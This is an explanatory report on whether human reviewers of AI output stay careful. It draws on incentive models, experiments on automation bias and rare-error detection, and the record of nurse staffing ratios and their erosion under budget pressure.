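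In the paper's analysis, reviewers keep some incentive to check as long as they cannot be certain which cases are seeded, but partial suspicion shrinks it. If a reviewer can infer that a case has only a 1% chance of being seeded, the $25 bonus is worth 20 cents of effort, and the reviewer will skip a check that takes a dollar's worth.

The model also leaves out a way to cheat. Its reviewers can either accept the AI's output or work to find an error, but a reviewer of yes-or-no decisions could reverse them all. With 5% of cases seeded, this would earn $1.25 a case for no effort, which beats careful checking. A workable scheme therefore also has to include known correct cases and deduct money for changing them.

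Yin and colleagues tested the method on survey and protein data, and report that it cut the budget needed for a given statistical precision by about 80% and 70%. Those savings assume that reviewers respond to the bonus as the theory predicts. They are good evidence for the statistics, but not for how a tired claims reviewer would behave. (Airport security has long used planted images of weapons, which is closer to a real test.)

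### When the worker or employer chooses less care

Many people who use AI at work aren't assigned to check it. They decide for themselves whether to do a task by hand, use the AI and check its work, or use the AI without checking. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model this choice and find that a small change in a worker's ability can change which option they choose.

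The payoffs from the paper's illustrative example show how this happens. A worker gains 8 points from success, loses 6 from failure, and succeeds 75% of the time by hand. Suppose doing the task by hand takes 1.5 points of effort, and the worker spots AI errors too poorly for checking to be worthwhile. Working by hand then yields 3 points on average, after effort. Handing everything to an AI that succeeds 64% of the time yields 2.96, so the worker keeps working by hand. If the AI improves to 65%, handing everything over yields 3.1, so the worker switches, and the success rate falls from 75% to 65%.

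In the example, the employer cares more about success and failure than the worker does, and the value of this worker's work to the employer falls from 7.05 points to 4.9. This happens even though nobody in the model is biased or misjudges the AI. Workers who are good at checking can become more valuable with the same software, so an average across all staff could hide the loss. The worker's choice also changes abruptly, so there may be no gradual decline for a manager to notice.

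Employers may also stop asking for careful work. In Fahn, Li and Sun (2026), in *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, high effort always produces a good result, while low effort does so with probability g. The employer cannot observe effort and cannot make the worker pay for failures. To make high effort worthwhile, it must pay at least this much for a good result:

(cost of high effort − cost of low effort) / (1 − g)

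They assume that AI makes all work easier, especially work done to a merely acceptable standard. That seems true of reviewing, where approving a finished draft takes one click, but reading the file behind it may take as long as ever.

Suppose high effort costs the worker 10, low effort costs 6, and g, the chance that low effort still produces a good result, is 80%. The employer has to pay 20 for careful work. If AI reduces the effort costs to 9 and 3, the necessary pay rises to 30, even though the work is now easier. If a good result is worth 80, the employer used to make 60 from careful work and 58 from low-effort work, for which it only has to cover the worker's effort. With AI, it makes 50 from careful work and 61 from low-effort work. It therefore redesigns the job around low-effort work and makes 1 more than it did before AI, while the worker ends up 10 worse off.

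Pay for careful work must also rise when low effort succeeds more often. If g rises from 80% to 98%, the denominator shrinks to a tenth, and the pay must be ten times as high. Colliard and Zhao (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers*, identify this free-riding effect in finance, where better AI raises the chance that an investment succeeds even when the worker shirks. AI can therefore raise these workers' pay, as long as the employer still wants their effort.

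### Salaries, licences and conscience

Most nurses, teachers and claims doctors earn a salary rather than a fee for each correct output. In the simple model, R is then zero and they would never check anything. Many do check, so something else must motivate them.

Fear of losing the job may motivate reviewers much as a bonus does, since skipping a check saves effort now but risks future pay. This fear also weakens as errors become rarer, because there are fewer chances to be caught. If supervisors could observe real effort, they could pay for it directly, and careful checking would no longer cost more to secure as errors became rarer. But software usually records time on the page and files opened, both of which reviewers can produce without thinking. Colleagues may see more. Cheng, Dogan and Yildirim (2025) model teams in which each worker observes the effort of the person before them, and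 ask which workers a firm should replace with AI. Each replacement can remove someone who would have noticed a colleague cutting corners.

Sharing a bonus among reviewers weakens each one's incentive to check carefully. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* summarises a classic model by the economist Bengt Holmström, in which people who share the returns from joint work put in too little effort because each bears the full cost of their own effort but gets only part of the return. If 20 reviewers split the losses from errors equally and the error rate is 1%, a check that costs a reviewer $1 prevents $16 of harm but saves that reviewer only 80 cents.

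Budget pressure acts on the other side of the inequality by raising c. When managers set a quota of cases, a careful check takes effort and also leaves another case unfinished at the end of the day. If that raises c from $1 to $3, every bonus calculated above must triple. A hospital can therefore weaken its reviewers' incentive to check carefully even if it leaves their pay unchanged.

Penalties change the theory more than anything else. Suppose the employer pays a flat $1.25 per case and fines the reviewer for each error that gets through. At a 1% error rate, a $125 fine is enough to secure checking. A careful reviewer misses a fifth of the errors, so the expected fine is 25 cents per case. At 0.1%, the fine must be $1,250, but the expected fine is still 25 cents and the employer still pays only $1.25. The paradox therefore comes from the assumption that pay can't go below zero.

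No hospital could fine a clerk a thousand cases' pay for one mistake, but the threat of losing a professional licence has a similar effect. Suppose losing a licence would cost a doctor $500,000. At a 0.1% error rate, checking is worthwhile for the doctor if at least one missed error in 400 leads to that loss. At 0.01%, it has to be at least one in 40. The threat can therefore sustain checking at some error rates too low for bonuses to work, but only if somebody traces errors back to the reviewer. This incentive is weaker for the unlicensed staff who might replace expensive professionals.

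Legal liability raises the same issue for organisations. *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2025) studies how to divide liability between the manufacturer, who chooses how accurate the AI is, and the user, who chooses how much effort to make. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh) concludes that making the organisations that operate AI liable can be desirable only if it leads them to monitor the AI. Otherwise, liability changes who pays for the harm but doesn't prevent it.

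According to Wharton's summary, professional norms alone cannot sustain attention when AI rarely fails. That probably depends on the norm. A reviewer who takes pride in catching mistakes gets less of that reward as mistakes become rarer, as with a bonus for catching them. A reviewer who would be ashamed to sign an unread file feels the same shame at any error rate, and will keep checking if that shame outweighs the effort. Fahn and colleagues allow for some of this by treating low effort as whatever a worker would do without incentives, which may include conscientious work. None of these models explains how a norm survives once most colleagues have started approving files without reading them.

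### What people do when the pay changes

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, tested bonuses on 180 people recruited online. Participants had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images, and could either accept the AI's suggestion for an image or classify it themselves. One group earned 6 pence for each correct answer. A second earned 3 pence, plus 3 more if they had classified the image themselves. A third earned 3 pence, plus 6 more if they had classified the image themselves and the AI had low confidence on it.

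| | Flat pay | Bonus on every image | Bonus when AI is unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer outright | 51% | 13% | 20% |
| "Solved" it but gave the AI's answer | 17% | 38% | 27% |
| Overall accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy where people outperform AI | 50% | 48% | 57% |

Money changed what people did, as the models predict. But many of those who could earn a bonus on every image chose to "solve" the image and then submitted the AI's answer. Some may have examined the image and agreed with the AI, but others said they chose to "solve" for the bonus. An employer who pays for visible signs of checking should expect some workers to produce those signs without checking.

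The effect on accuracy is much less certain. The paper reports statistically significant differences in overall accuracy, but each group made only about 1,500 classifications, and gaps of one percentage point could easily be due to chance. The seven-point gain on images where people outperform the AI is more persuasive, because the targeted bonus was meant to direct effort to those images. But the AI was often wrong on them, so the experiment provides little evidence about errors that occur once in a thousand cases.

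Other experiments suggest that reviewers can also rely on AI too little. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people checking facts made less effort when the AI was confident, which fits the theory. But they also gave its predictions too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgement. Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better* describes a study of hundreds of radiologists, who did about as well with an AI tool as without it, even though the tool alone outperformed roughly three-quarters of them. Such reviewers need to learn when to trust the AI, and paying them to disagree with it more often could make them less accurate.

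In the fact-checking experiment, the best policy was to automate the cases where the AI was confident and give people the uncertain ones. This policy also eases the incentive problem, since people then work where errors are common. It requires the AI's confidence to be reliable, because nobody would check the cases where it was confident but wrong.

All the calculations above hold q, the reviewer's ability to catch errors, at 0.8. *The Institutional Window* (2026) models how that ability fades when people learn mainly from the AI's failures. To keep their skill, they must do at least a share γ / (φπ + γ) of their work without relying on the AI, where π is the AI's failure rate, φ is how fast people learn from failures, and γ is how fast they forget. As π approaches zero, this share approaches 100%. For radiologists, the paper estimates it at more than nine cases in ten, which would cancel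 most of the labour saving that justified buying the software. If a hospital skips this practice, q may fall along with p. If q dropped from 0.8 to 0.4, every bonus would have to double, including the one for planted errors.

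## How well do people check machine output when they are rushed?

In the pay calculations, reviewers caught 80% of errors whenever they made the effort to look. Real detection rates vary with how fast people work, how rare the errors are and whether software has already suggested an answer. Most of the experiments are in medicine, where researchers can compare a reader's verdict with a known diagnosis.

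### Working at double speed

In a 2015 pilot study, Sokolovskaya and colleagues measured how long five hospital radiologists usually took to read a scan. Each then read 12 abdominal CT scans at that pace and 12 others, of similar difficulty, twice as fast. Major misses rose from 6 in 60 reports to 16 in 60. Four of the five did worse when they hurried, and one did better. With so few readers, the true relative increase could be much smaller or larger.

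Rushing did less harm in a simpler task. Trueblood, Holmes and colleagues (2018), in *The impact of speed and bias on the cognitive processes of experts*, showed 37 students and 19 pathologists pictures of single white blood cells and asked whether each was a leukaemia cell. Among the most experienced pathologists, d′ (a measure of how well someone tells the two kinds of cell apart) fell from 2.73 with five seconds per picture to 2.50 with one second. A pathologist with no bias towards either answer would then detect about 89% of leukaemia cells instead of 91%. Less experienced pathologists' scores fell further, from 2.22 to 1.86, but only the students' drop was statistically significant.

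The one-second limit was hardly a rush for an expert, though. The researchers chose it because three expert raters had given about half of their answers within that time. Even so, a model of the choices and response times suggested that both pathologists and students became less cautious, answering on less evidence.

The two results are compatible. According to *Computed tomographic colonography*, fast reading may reduce accuracy only slightly on plain X-rays but commonly harms it on scans made up of many images. A claims file or a long medical history is more like these scans, because the reviewer has to find the relevant page before judging it.

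Records from ordinary practice are harder to interpret. Hanna and colleagues analysed almost 3 million cases from a company that reads scans remotely. Shifts with at least one serious error averaged 13 examinations an hour, against 11 for shifts without one. But a busier shift has more chances to contain an error, so some gap would appear even if pace did no harm. AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?* describes a comparison that found no sign of haste. On average, 27 CT scans with reporting errors had taken 25.8 minutes to report, and correctly reported ones 25.0. The sample was small, and hard scans take longer and produce more errors, which could hide the effect of rushing.

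### When errors are rare

Wolfe and colleagues (2005) had people search images for a target and varied how often one was present. When the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%, the share of targets that people missed rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect*.

Reviewers miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, which is a problem for anyone who checks AI, because better software makes errors rarer. Suppose the share of wrong outputs falls from 50% to 1%, and the reviewer's misses follow Wolfe's figures. Out of 1,000 outputs, the errors left after review fall from 35 to 3, so the public is much better off. But the reviewer now catches only 7 of the 10 errors in those outputs. Had the detection rate stayed at 93%, fewer than one error would have got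 through.

Professionals miss rare targets too. Evans and colleagues added mammograms with known cancers to radiologists' ordinary workload, and the radiologists missed 30% of the cancers, compared with 12% in a session where half of the mammograms showed cancer. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites this work and a similar finding for US airport screeners, and describes the effect as stubborn. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* gives miss rates as high as 95% for baggage screeners, but that figure comes from covert tests in which inspectors tried to get weapons through, so it reflects concealment as well as rarity.

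Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people on searches in which 10% or 50% of the displays held a target. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, they attribute most of the misses to drifting attention. If they are right, records of the time spent on each file would not reveal these lapses.

### When the software answers first

The experiments on rarity leave readers to form their own view. A reviewer of AI output usually starts from the machine's. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) studied this with 27 radiologists, who rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. Beside each image was a suggestion that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. In fact the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review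 of AI in clinical reasoning, gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

| Reader's experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The comparison is between good and bad advice, with no results for readers working alone, so part of each drop comes from losing helpful advice rather than from being harmed by bad advice. The drops are still very large, and experience reduced but did not eliminate them.

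In another study, wrong AI advice did not sway very experienced readers. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on 20 brain scans, some with AI markings on harmless features. Inexperienced readers called those marked scans unremarkable in 63% of readings without the AI but in only 23% with it. For very experienced readers, the figure was 63% both with and without it. Each percentage rests on 30 readings, but in both studies wrong advice swayed the least experienced readers most, which supports the worry about hiring cheaper reviewers once software makes the diagnosis.

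People can also be misled when software flags nothing. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service looked at 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI had failed to mark, their median detection rate was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The researchers had packed the test set with errors, so the figures are a poor guide to performance on a normal day. The effect still matters outside breast screening, because insurers and benefits offices also use software to identify which files look routine.

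People follow wrong advice from other people as readily as from machines. In an experiment that Sánchez cites, the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about as much whether they thought it came from a machine or a human expert. But at work, a machine can produce a recommendation on every case before the reviewer opens it, which few colleagues do.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI's estimate in view. In each round, the experts did half of the images under time pressure. About 7% of the time, they abandoned a correct first estimate for a wrong one from the AI. Some of this may be ordinary inconsistency, since people rarely give identical estimates two weeks apart.

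Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, but it did make the experts rely more on the AI, and when they followed its wrong advice, their answers ended up further from the truth. The AI's estimate counted for nearly as much in the final answer as the expert's own earlier one. Yet the advice raised accuracy overall and reduced the accuracy lost to time pressure when experts worked unaided. Rushed pathologists therefore did better with the AI than without it, but were less effective at checking it.

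### Checking what a language model wrote

A person can check a box that a machine has drawn around a suspicious spot in a moment. Sánchez suggests that checking a fluent diagnosis takes longer because it requires much the same reasoning as reaching the diagnosis from scratch, though nobody has tested this directly.

Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care doctors a simulated inbox of patient messages with AI-drafted replies, and planted errors in four of the drafts. Most of the doctors missed each error, and they sent between 35% and 45% of the flawed drafts unedited.

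Knowing about AI's weaknesses may not be enough to catch its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial with 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six invented cases and could consult GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. For one group, the researchers planted serious errors in the model's advice on three of the cases. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of the doctors in both groups consulted the model, and that those who got the flawed advice reasoned significantly worse. Newer models make fewer mistakes of this kind, but that doesn't make the remaining ones easier to spot.

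*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found 35 studies of AI-drafted replies. In live pilots, clinicians used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those they used. These results offer only limited reassurance, because many of the studies measured how much of the text changed. Like an override rate, that measure can miss uncorrected errors. A doctor can rewrite the greeting, shorten the reply and leave a wrong dose in place.

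Some errors can't be detected from a reply's wording. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* includes a test by Tse and colleagues on messages sent through teenagers' accounts. GPT-4 recognised 76% of the messages that someone else, such as a parent, had written on the teenager's behalf. A reply to one of the other 24% could be polite, clear and medically sound but address the wrong person.

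Careful checking may also use up the time that the draft was supposed to save. The scoping review found inconsistent time savings, although many clinicians felt less burdened. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports on an analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and doctors in a rural US health system, which concluded that editing AI drafts may take longer than writing the replies. The researchers compared AI drafts with real answers, which is weaker evidence than timing doctors at work. If the conclusion is right, a clinic that adds appointments because it expects drafts to save time can fit them in only by having its doctors check less than they should.

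Results were better in a study of default judgments, which are court rulings against people who never answered a lawsuit. In debt cases, a reviewer has to confirm that the creditor's documents support the claim. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) compared 204 paired reviews with and without an AI assistant that cited passages in the file. Reviewers with the assistant were more accurate, and 24% to 34% faster depending on the requirement they were checking. They raised fewer false objections, with no sign of missing more real ones. Finding the right page in a debt file is slow but reading it is quick, so the assistant probably saved search time, which reviewers can cut without checking less carefully.

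### Does the skill fade?

All of these experiments test people who could, in principle, do the job alone. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology*, asked whether people keep that ability once AI becomes routine. They studied four Polish centres where software had begun to highlight possible growths during colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. They compared colonoscopies performed *without* the AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after, 1,443 in total, by 19 experienced doctors. The share in which the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

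The fall is large enough to matter to patients, and it remained after statistical adjustment. But the researchers compared two periods and did not assign doctors to use AI or not, so different patients, the season or some other change at the centres could account for part of the drop. Three months is also too short to show whether it lasts. Even if the effect is real, doctors might have paid less attention on days without the software rather than lost skill.

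A Norwegian trial is relevant to that last possibility. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before the doctors had the software, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The team counted examinations in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

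| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The software helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it, and neither group's detection changed significantly between the first phase and the last. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on their other patients, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Both results would fit a reliance that wears off after the software is removed, which would be easier to reverse than a true loss of skill.

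The Norwegian result does not rule out some loss, however. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall to about 23%. The inexperienced doctors had 17 more months of practice by the last phase, which could have masked a decline, and three of them did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in that phase. For people who learn with AI from the start, the early evidence is favourable. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared six doctors and found that those whose first training included the software later did better-quality independent work than those trained conventionally.

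### From the laboratory to a salaried job

Laboratory results could exaggerate the problem. Nobody in an experiment harms a patient or loses a licence, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the strength of automation bias appears to vary with accountability, the task and the interface. A salaried doctor can also set a puzzling case aside and ask a colleague, which most experiments don't allow.

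These experiments could just as easily understate the problem. The suggestions in Dratsch's study were wrong in 30% of the test cases, and half the cases in the GPT-4o trial contained planted errors. Anyone who sees that many mistakes has reason to grow suspicious, whereas a reviewer who has spent months with software that errs once in a hundred cases has reason to relax. The experiments are also short. When Edwards and colleagues had 14 radiologists report on batches of images at different speeds, nearly all coped with half their usual time, but they said they could not keep it up.

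Evidence from real workplaces is mixed. Evans and colleagues inserted cancers into a normal workload, and experienced professionals missed them at about the rate Wolfe had found in the laboratory. Of these effects, rarity therefore has the best support outside the laboratory. In MASAI, a Swedish trial with 105,934 women, AI-supported mammogram reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the usual two readers, and cut the reading workload by 44%. If readers deferred to the AI, that did not cancel the benefit. However, MASAI saved labour by having people do fewer readings rather than by giving them less time for each.

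So salaried professionals are probably affected in the same direction as the laboratory subjects, but not to the same degree. A manager shouldn't assume that staff will miss 80% of the software's mistakes, as Dratsch's least experienced readers did, or that professional pride will keep the figure near zero.

### What helps

Some evidence suggests that asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer reduces overreliance. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this and two other ways of slowing people down on about 200 online participants, who used a simulated AI to choose healthier ingredients for meals. These designs reduced overreliance more than explanations did, but participants disliked the ones that worked best. Deciding first also means doing the work twice, which is hard to justify on a tight budget. Some new products give users no chance to decide first. *Real-Time Artificial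 Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested a voice assistant that made suggestions while doctors were still questioning the patient, and reported signs of overreliance.

Explanations have a mixed record. Sánchez warns that a rationale produced after the fact can be persuasive without reflecting how the model reached its answer, so it may raise trust in right and wrong outputs alike. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* notes that research has mostly scored the models' diagnoses and neglected how their explanations affect doctors. By contrast, the assistant for debt cases pointed to evidence that the reviewer could read, which can help the reviewer notice a wrong answer.

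The trial with 44 doctors comes closest to testing whether training helps, but all of them had taken the course. It shows that the doctors were still vulnerable after training, but not whether untrained doctors would have done worse.

Wolfe's team tried seven ways to help people find rare targets, including having them search in pairs and forcing them to respond more slowly. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback on each answer raised detection, but they also raised false alarms. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that unequal monetary rewards improved the detection of rare targets, although rarity had a stronger influence than reward when the two conflicted.

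The failure of forced slowness suggests that workload limits won't restore attention just by giving people more time. They should help more where the problem is haste, as with the CT scans, but no one has established how many scans a radiologist can read in a day without losing accuracy. Limits on doctors' hours show the risk of guessing. New York restricted trainee doctors to 80 hours a week in 1989, and Bertrand Bell, who led the commission behind the rule, later wrote that he had worked it out "on my porch". Similar limits across the US let trainees sleep more, but a meta-analysis found no consistent gain in patient safety. A cap on hours doesn't slow the pace of work, and if a hospital shortens shifts without assigning fewer scans, its doctors have to read faster.

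## Do nurse staffing rules hold when money is short?

A *staffing ratio* limits the number of patients, pupils or residents per member of staff, which makes it harder to get round than a cap on hours. California has had ratios for hospital nurses since 2004, so there are two decades of experience with using the law to stop budget pressure from reducing the human attention patients receive.

Part of a nurse's job is to notice when patients are getting worse. Aiken, Clarke and colleagues (2002), in *Hospital Nurse Staffing and Patient Mortality, Nurse Burnout, and Job Dissatisfaction*, describe hospital nurses as an "around-the-clock surveillance system" for this purpose. Heavy workloads leave less time for this surveillance. One in four nurses said they had no time to do it properly, according to Walter Sermeus's keynote at the *European Academy of Nursing Science 2016 Summer Conference*,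 which drew on a study of more than 33,000 nurses in 12 countries.

But nurses also wash, feed and treat people, which makes ratios an imperfect guide to AI review. When a ward is short of nurses, call bells go unanswered and families complain. When an insurer's reviewers stop reading files, the office looks the same as before. So if budgets wear down even nurse ratios, rules that protect review time are probably in more danger, whereas a ratio that survives is only weak evidence that a review rule would. Ratios also limit how many patients share a nurse, not how many decisions the nurse makes. (A cap on cases checked per day, as in cervical screening, is a closer equivalent.)

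### How much does one more patient matter?

Aiken's team linked a survey of 10,184 nurses to the records of 232,342 surgical patients in 168 Pennsylvania hospitals. For each extra patient per nurse, the odds of dying within 30 days were 7% higher, as were the odds of *failure to rescue*, which means dying after a complication such as pneumonia. Failure to rescue is the closest thing in nursing to a missed error, because somebody has to notice the complication in time to treat it. The team estimated that if every hospital had eight patients per nurse instead of four, five more of every 1,000 surgical patients would die, as would 18 more of every 1,000 with complications.

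These figures compare different hospitals at one point in time, so something other than staffing may explain part of the gap. Before any adjustment, the odds of death were 14% higher for each extra patient per nurse. Adjusting for how ill the patients were reduced this to 9%, and also adjusting for the hospital's size, teaching role and technology reduced it to 7%. Hospitals with more nurses may also have better managers, which the study could not measure, so the true effect might be smaller. It could also be larger, because hospitals tend to put more nurses where patients are sickest, which hides some of the benefit.

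Aiken's European study (2014) found almost the same figure among 422,730 surgical patients in 300 hospitals across nine countries. It also found that the odds of death were about 7% lower when the share of nurses with a bachelor's degree was ten percentage points higher. The agreement between the two studies is weaker evidence than it seems, because they had the same design and could share the same bias.

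A study of Queensland, Australia, by Matthew McHugh, Aiken and colleagues (2021) had a better design, because it followed hospitals with and without ratios over time. In July 2016 the state limited 27 public hospitals to an average of four patients per nurse by day and seven by night on medical and surgical wards. Another 28 hospitals carried on without ratios. After two years, the odds of dying within 30 days had fallen by 11% in the hospitals with ratios. In the others they had risen by an estimated 7%, which was not statistically significant. Shorter stays and fewer readmissions saved more than twice what the extra nurses cost. The government did not choose the 27 hospitals at random, so they may have been improving for other reasons.

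### More nurses, but no clear gain in safety

California's results were less encouraging. The state's 1999 law led to a limit of five patients per nurse on general medical and surgical wards. *The Effect of Hospital Nurse Staffing on Patient Health Outcomes* (Cook, Gaynor and colleagues, 2010; journal version 2012) grouped 294 hospitals by their staffing before the rule took effect. Hospitals that already met the limit had little need to change, so they served as a comparison.

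| Patients per nurse in 2000–2002 | Hospitals | Average patients per nurse, before and after | Deaths after complications, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 6 | 53 | 7.06 → 4.71 | 17.7% → 15.5% |
| 5 to 6 | 94 | 5.43 → 4.27 | 17.1% → 13.9% |
| 4 to 5 | 96 | 4.57 → 3.90 | 16.8% → 12.9% |
| 4 or fewer | 51 | 3.44 → 3.45 | 16.0% → 12.7% |

The rule improved staffing, and the worst-staffed hospitals reported a third fewer patients per nurse. But deaths after complications fell everywhere, including in hospitals where staffing had not changed. The death rate fell by about one percentage point less in the worst-staffed group than in the best-staffed group. If Aiken's 7% were purely an effect of staffing, it should have fallen by about two points more.

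Cook and colleagues also tried to isolate the part of each hospital's staffing change that was due to the law, predicting it from how far the hospital had been from the limit in 2000. They again found no significant effect on deaths, but their estimates were too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit.

Some of the improvement in staffing may have existed only in the statistics. *The Labor Market Effects of California's Minimum Nurse Staffing Law* (2013) found the same better ratios in hospitals' annual reports, but two national surveys showed no rise in the total number of registered nurses in California's hospitals or in the hours they worked. Hospitals may have moved nurses between units or changed how they recorded their time. If so, many patients got little extra attention, and there was no reason to expect their health to improve.

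Nurses' unions also worried that hospitals would pay for the extra nurses by cutting other staff and giving their tasks to nurses. The study of deaths could not test this. Cook and colleagues suggest that extra nurses may save lives only in combination with other things that good hospitals do, such as better equipment or policies. A nurse who spots a complication at night, for example, also needs a doctor to come and treat the patient.

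The Queensland study is stronger evidence that ratios can help, because its comparison hospitals had no ratio rule and it followed many more patients than nurses. California shows that a law can put more nurses at the bedside without helping them catch more problems. Counting reviewers may likewise be a poor measure of AI oversight.

### Cheaper staff and better-timed staff

England had no legal nurse-to-patient ratio when the managers of Stafford Hospital set out to save £10 million in 2006–07, about 8% of the hospital's turnover. They cut more than 150 posts, including nursing posts. The hospital's owner, the Mid Staffordshire NHS trust, was applying for foundation status, which would give it more control over its money but required healthy accounts. In 2009 the Healthcare Commission, then the regulator, reported that receptionists without clinical training were assessing emergency patients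 on arrival, and that nurses had turned off heart monitors because they did not know how to use them.

Robert Francis, the lawyer who led the public inquiry that reported in 2013, described patients left in soiled bedding and unable to reach water. The inquiry concluded that the trust had put financial balance, waiting-time targets and its application for foundation status ahead of acceptable care. The trust got its foundation status in February 2008, while this was going on. The savings appeared in its accounts straight away, but the harm became public only after high death rates and a campaign by patients' relatives led to an investigation.

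Francis recommended national guidance on staffing. In 2014 the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises England's health service, warned of a greater risk of harm when a registered nurse looks after more than eight patients during the day, but it did not set a fixed ratio. In 2015, as hospital deficits grew, NHS England halted NICE's programme of further staffing guidance.

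Nursing shortages can also become normal without a scandal. *Association Between Nurse Staffing Coverage and Patient Outcomes* examined eight public hospitals in Catalonia in 2016 and 2017. Patients needed an average of 4.5 hours of nursing a day and got 2.6. Patients who got at least 90% of the nursing they needed had a 59% lower risk of dying in hospital than the rest. That gap is too large to attribute to nursing alone, because the sickest patients need the most hours and so are the most likely both to fall short of 90% and to die.

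A legal minimum stops managers from cutting the number of staff, but they can still hire cheaper staff. From 2000 California required its nursing homes to provide 3.2 hours of nursing per resident per day, and an hour from a nurse aide counted as much as an hour from a registered nurse. Jordan Matsudaira (2014) found that homes below the minimum complied mainly by hiring aides, the cheapest staff who counted, with no clear improvement in residents' care. Min Chen and David Grabowski (2015) studied minimums in California and Ohio and also found more hours but a less skilled mix of staff, as well as fewer workers in supporting jobs such as cleaning. But inspectors recorded fewer severe failings, so the extra hours had some benefit.

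Whether this substitution matters depends on what the staff need to notice. *Nurse staffing and inpatient mortality in the English National Health Service* (Zaranko, Sanford and colleagues, 2022) compared days on the same wards in three hospitals, which removes any lasting differences between wards. It linked deaths to the number and seniority of registered nurses on duty, but not to the number of support workers or agency nurses, according to the summary in the Massachusetts Nurses Association's *Research Linking Safe Patient Limits to Patient Safety*. An insurer that replaced its doctors with clerks could likewise catch fewer errors with the same number of reviewers.

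California's hospitals, by contrast, did not shift toward less-qualified staff. The hospital ratio counts only licensed nurses, and Cook and colleagues found that registered nurses' share of licensed nursing hours rose slightly. A literature review by WFNHP (2024), a nurses' union, cites research showing that this share rose at the same rate in California as in other states.

Nursing homes can also raise staffing when they expect an inspection. US inspectors visit about once a year without notice, but a home that has not had a visit for eleven months can guess that one is coming. Fangli Geng, David Stevenson and David Grabowski (2019) examined a year of payroll records from 15,399 homes and found that staffing rose before and during inspections and fell afterwards. It also dropped at weekends, particularly for registered nurses. Predictable inspections have the same weakness as seeded test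 cases that reviewers can recognise.

Until the government began collecting payroll records, it relied on staffing figures that nursing homes reported themselves for the two weeks before an inspection, when they had the most reason to look good. The payroll records didn't force homes to hire nurses, but they showed for the first time that staffing fell after inspections.

### A federal minimum, repealed before it took effect

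In May 2024 the Biden administration tried to close some of these gaps. Its rule required every nursing home to have a registered nurse on site 24 hours a day. Each resident would get at least 33 minutes a day of a registered nurse's time, two hours and 27 minutes of an aide's, and about three and a half hours of nursing overall. A home could not meet the registered nurse minimum by hiring more aides. The deadlines ran from 2026 to 2029, with more time for rural homes.

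Opponents attacked the rule in court and in Congress. Axios (2025) reported in February that Senate Republicans' budget plan already counted scrapping it as a saving. On 7 April, a federal judge in Texas struck down the rule's main requirements. Axios' *Court tosses Biden nursing home staffing standard* (2025) quotes the head of the industry's trade group, who called the mandate unrealistic and said it had threatened to close homes. A judge in Iowa ruled against the rule in June.

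On 4 July Congress banned the government from enforcing the staffing minimums until the end of September 2034. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that this would cut federal spending by $23 billion over ten years, according to KFF's *Health Provisions in the 2025 Federal Budget Reconciliation Law* (2025). In September the government dropped its Fifth Circuit appeal, *American Health Care Association v. Robert F. Kennedy, Jr* (2025), and in October it dropped its Eighth Circuit appeal, *State of Kansas v. Robert F. Kennedy, Jr* (2025).

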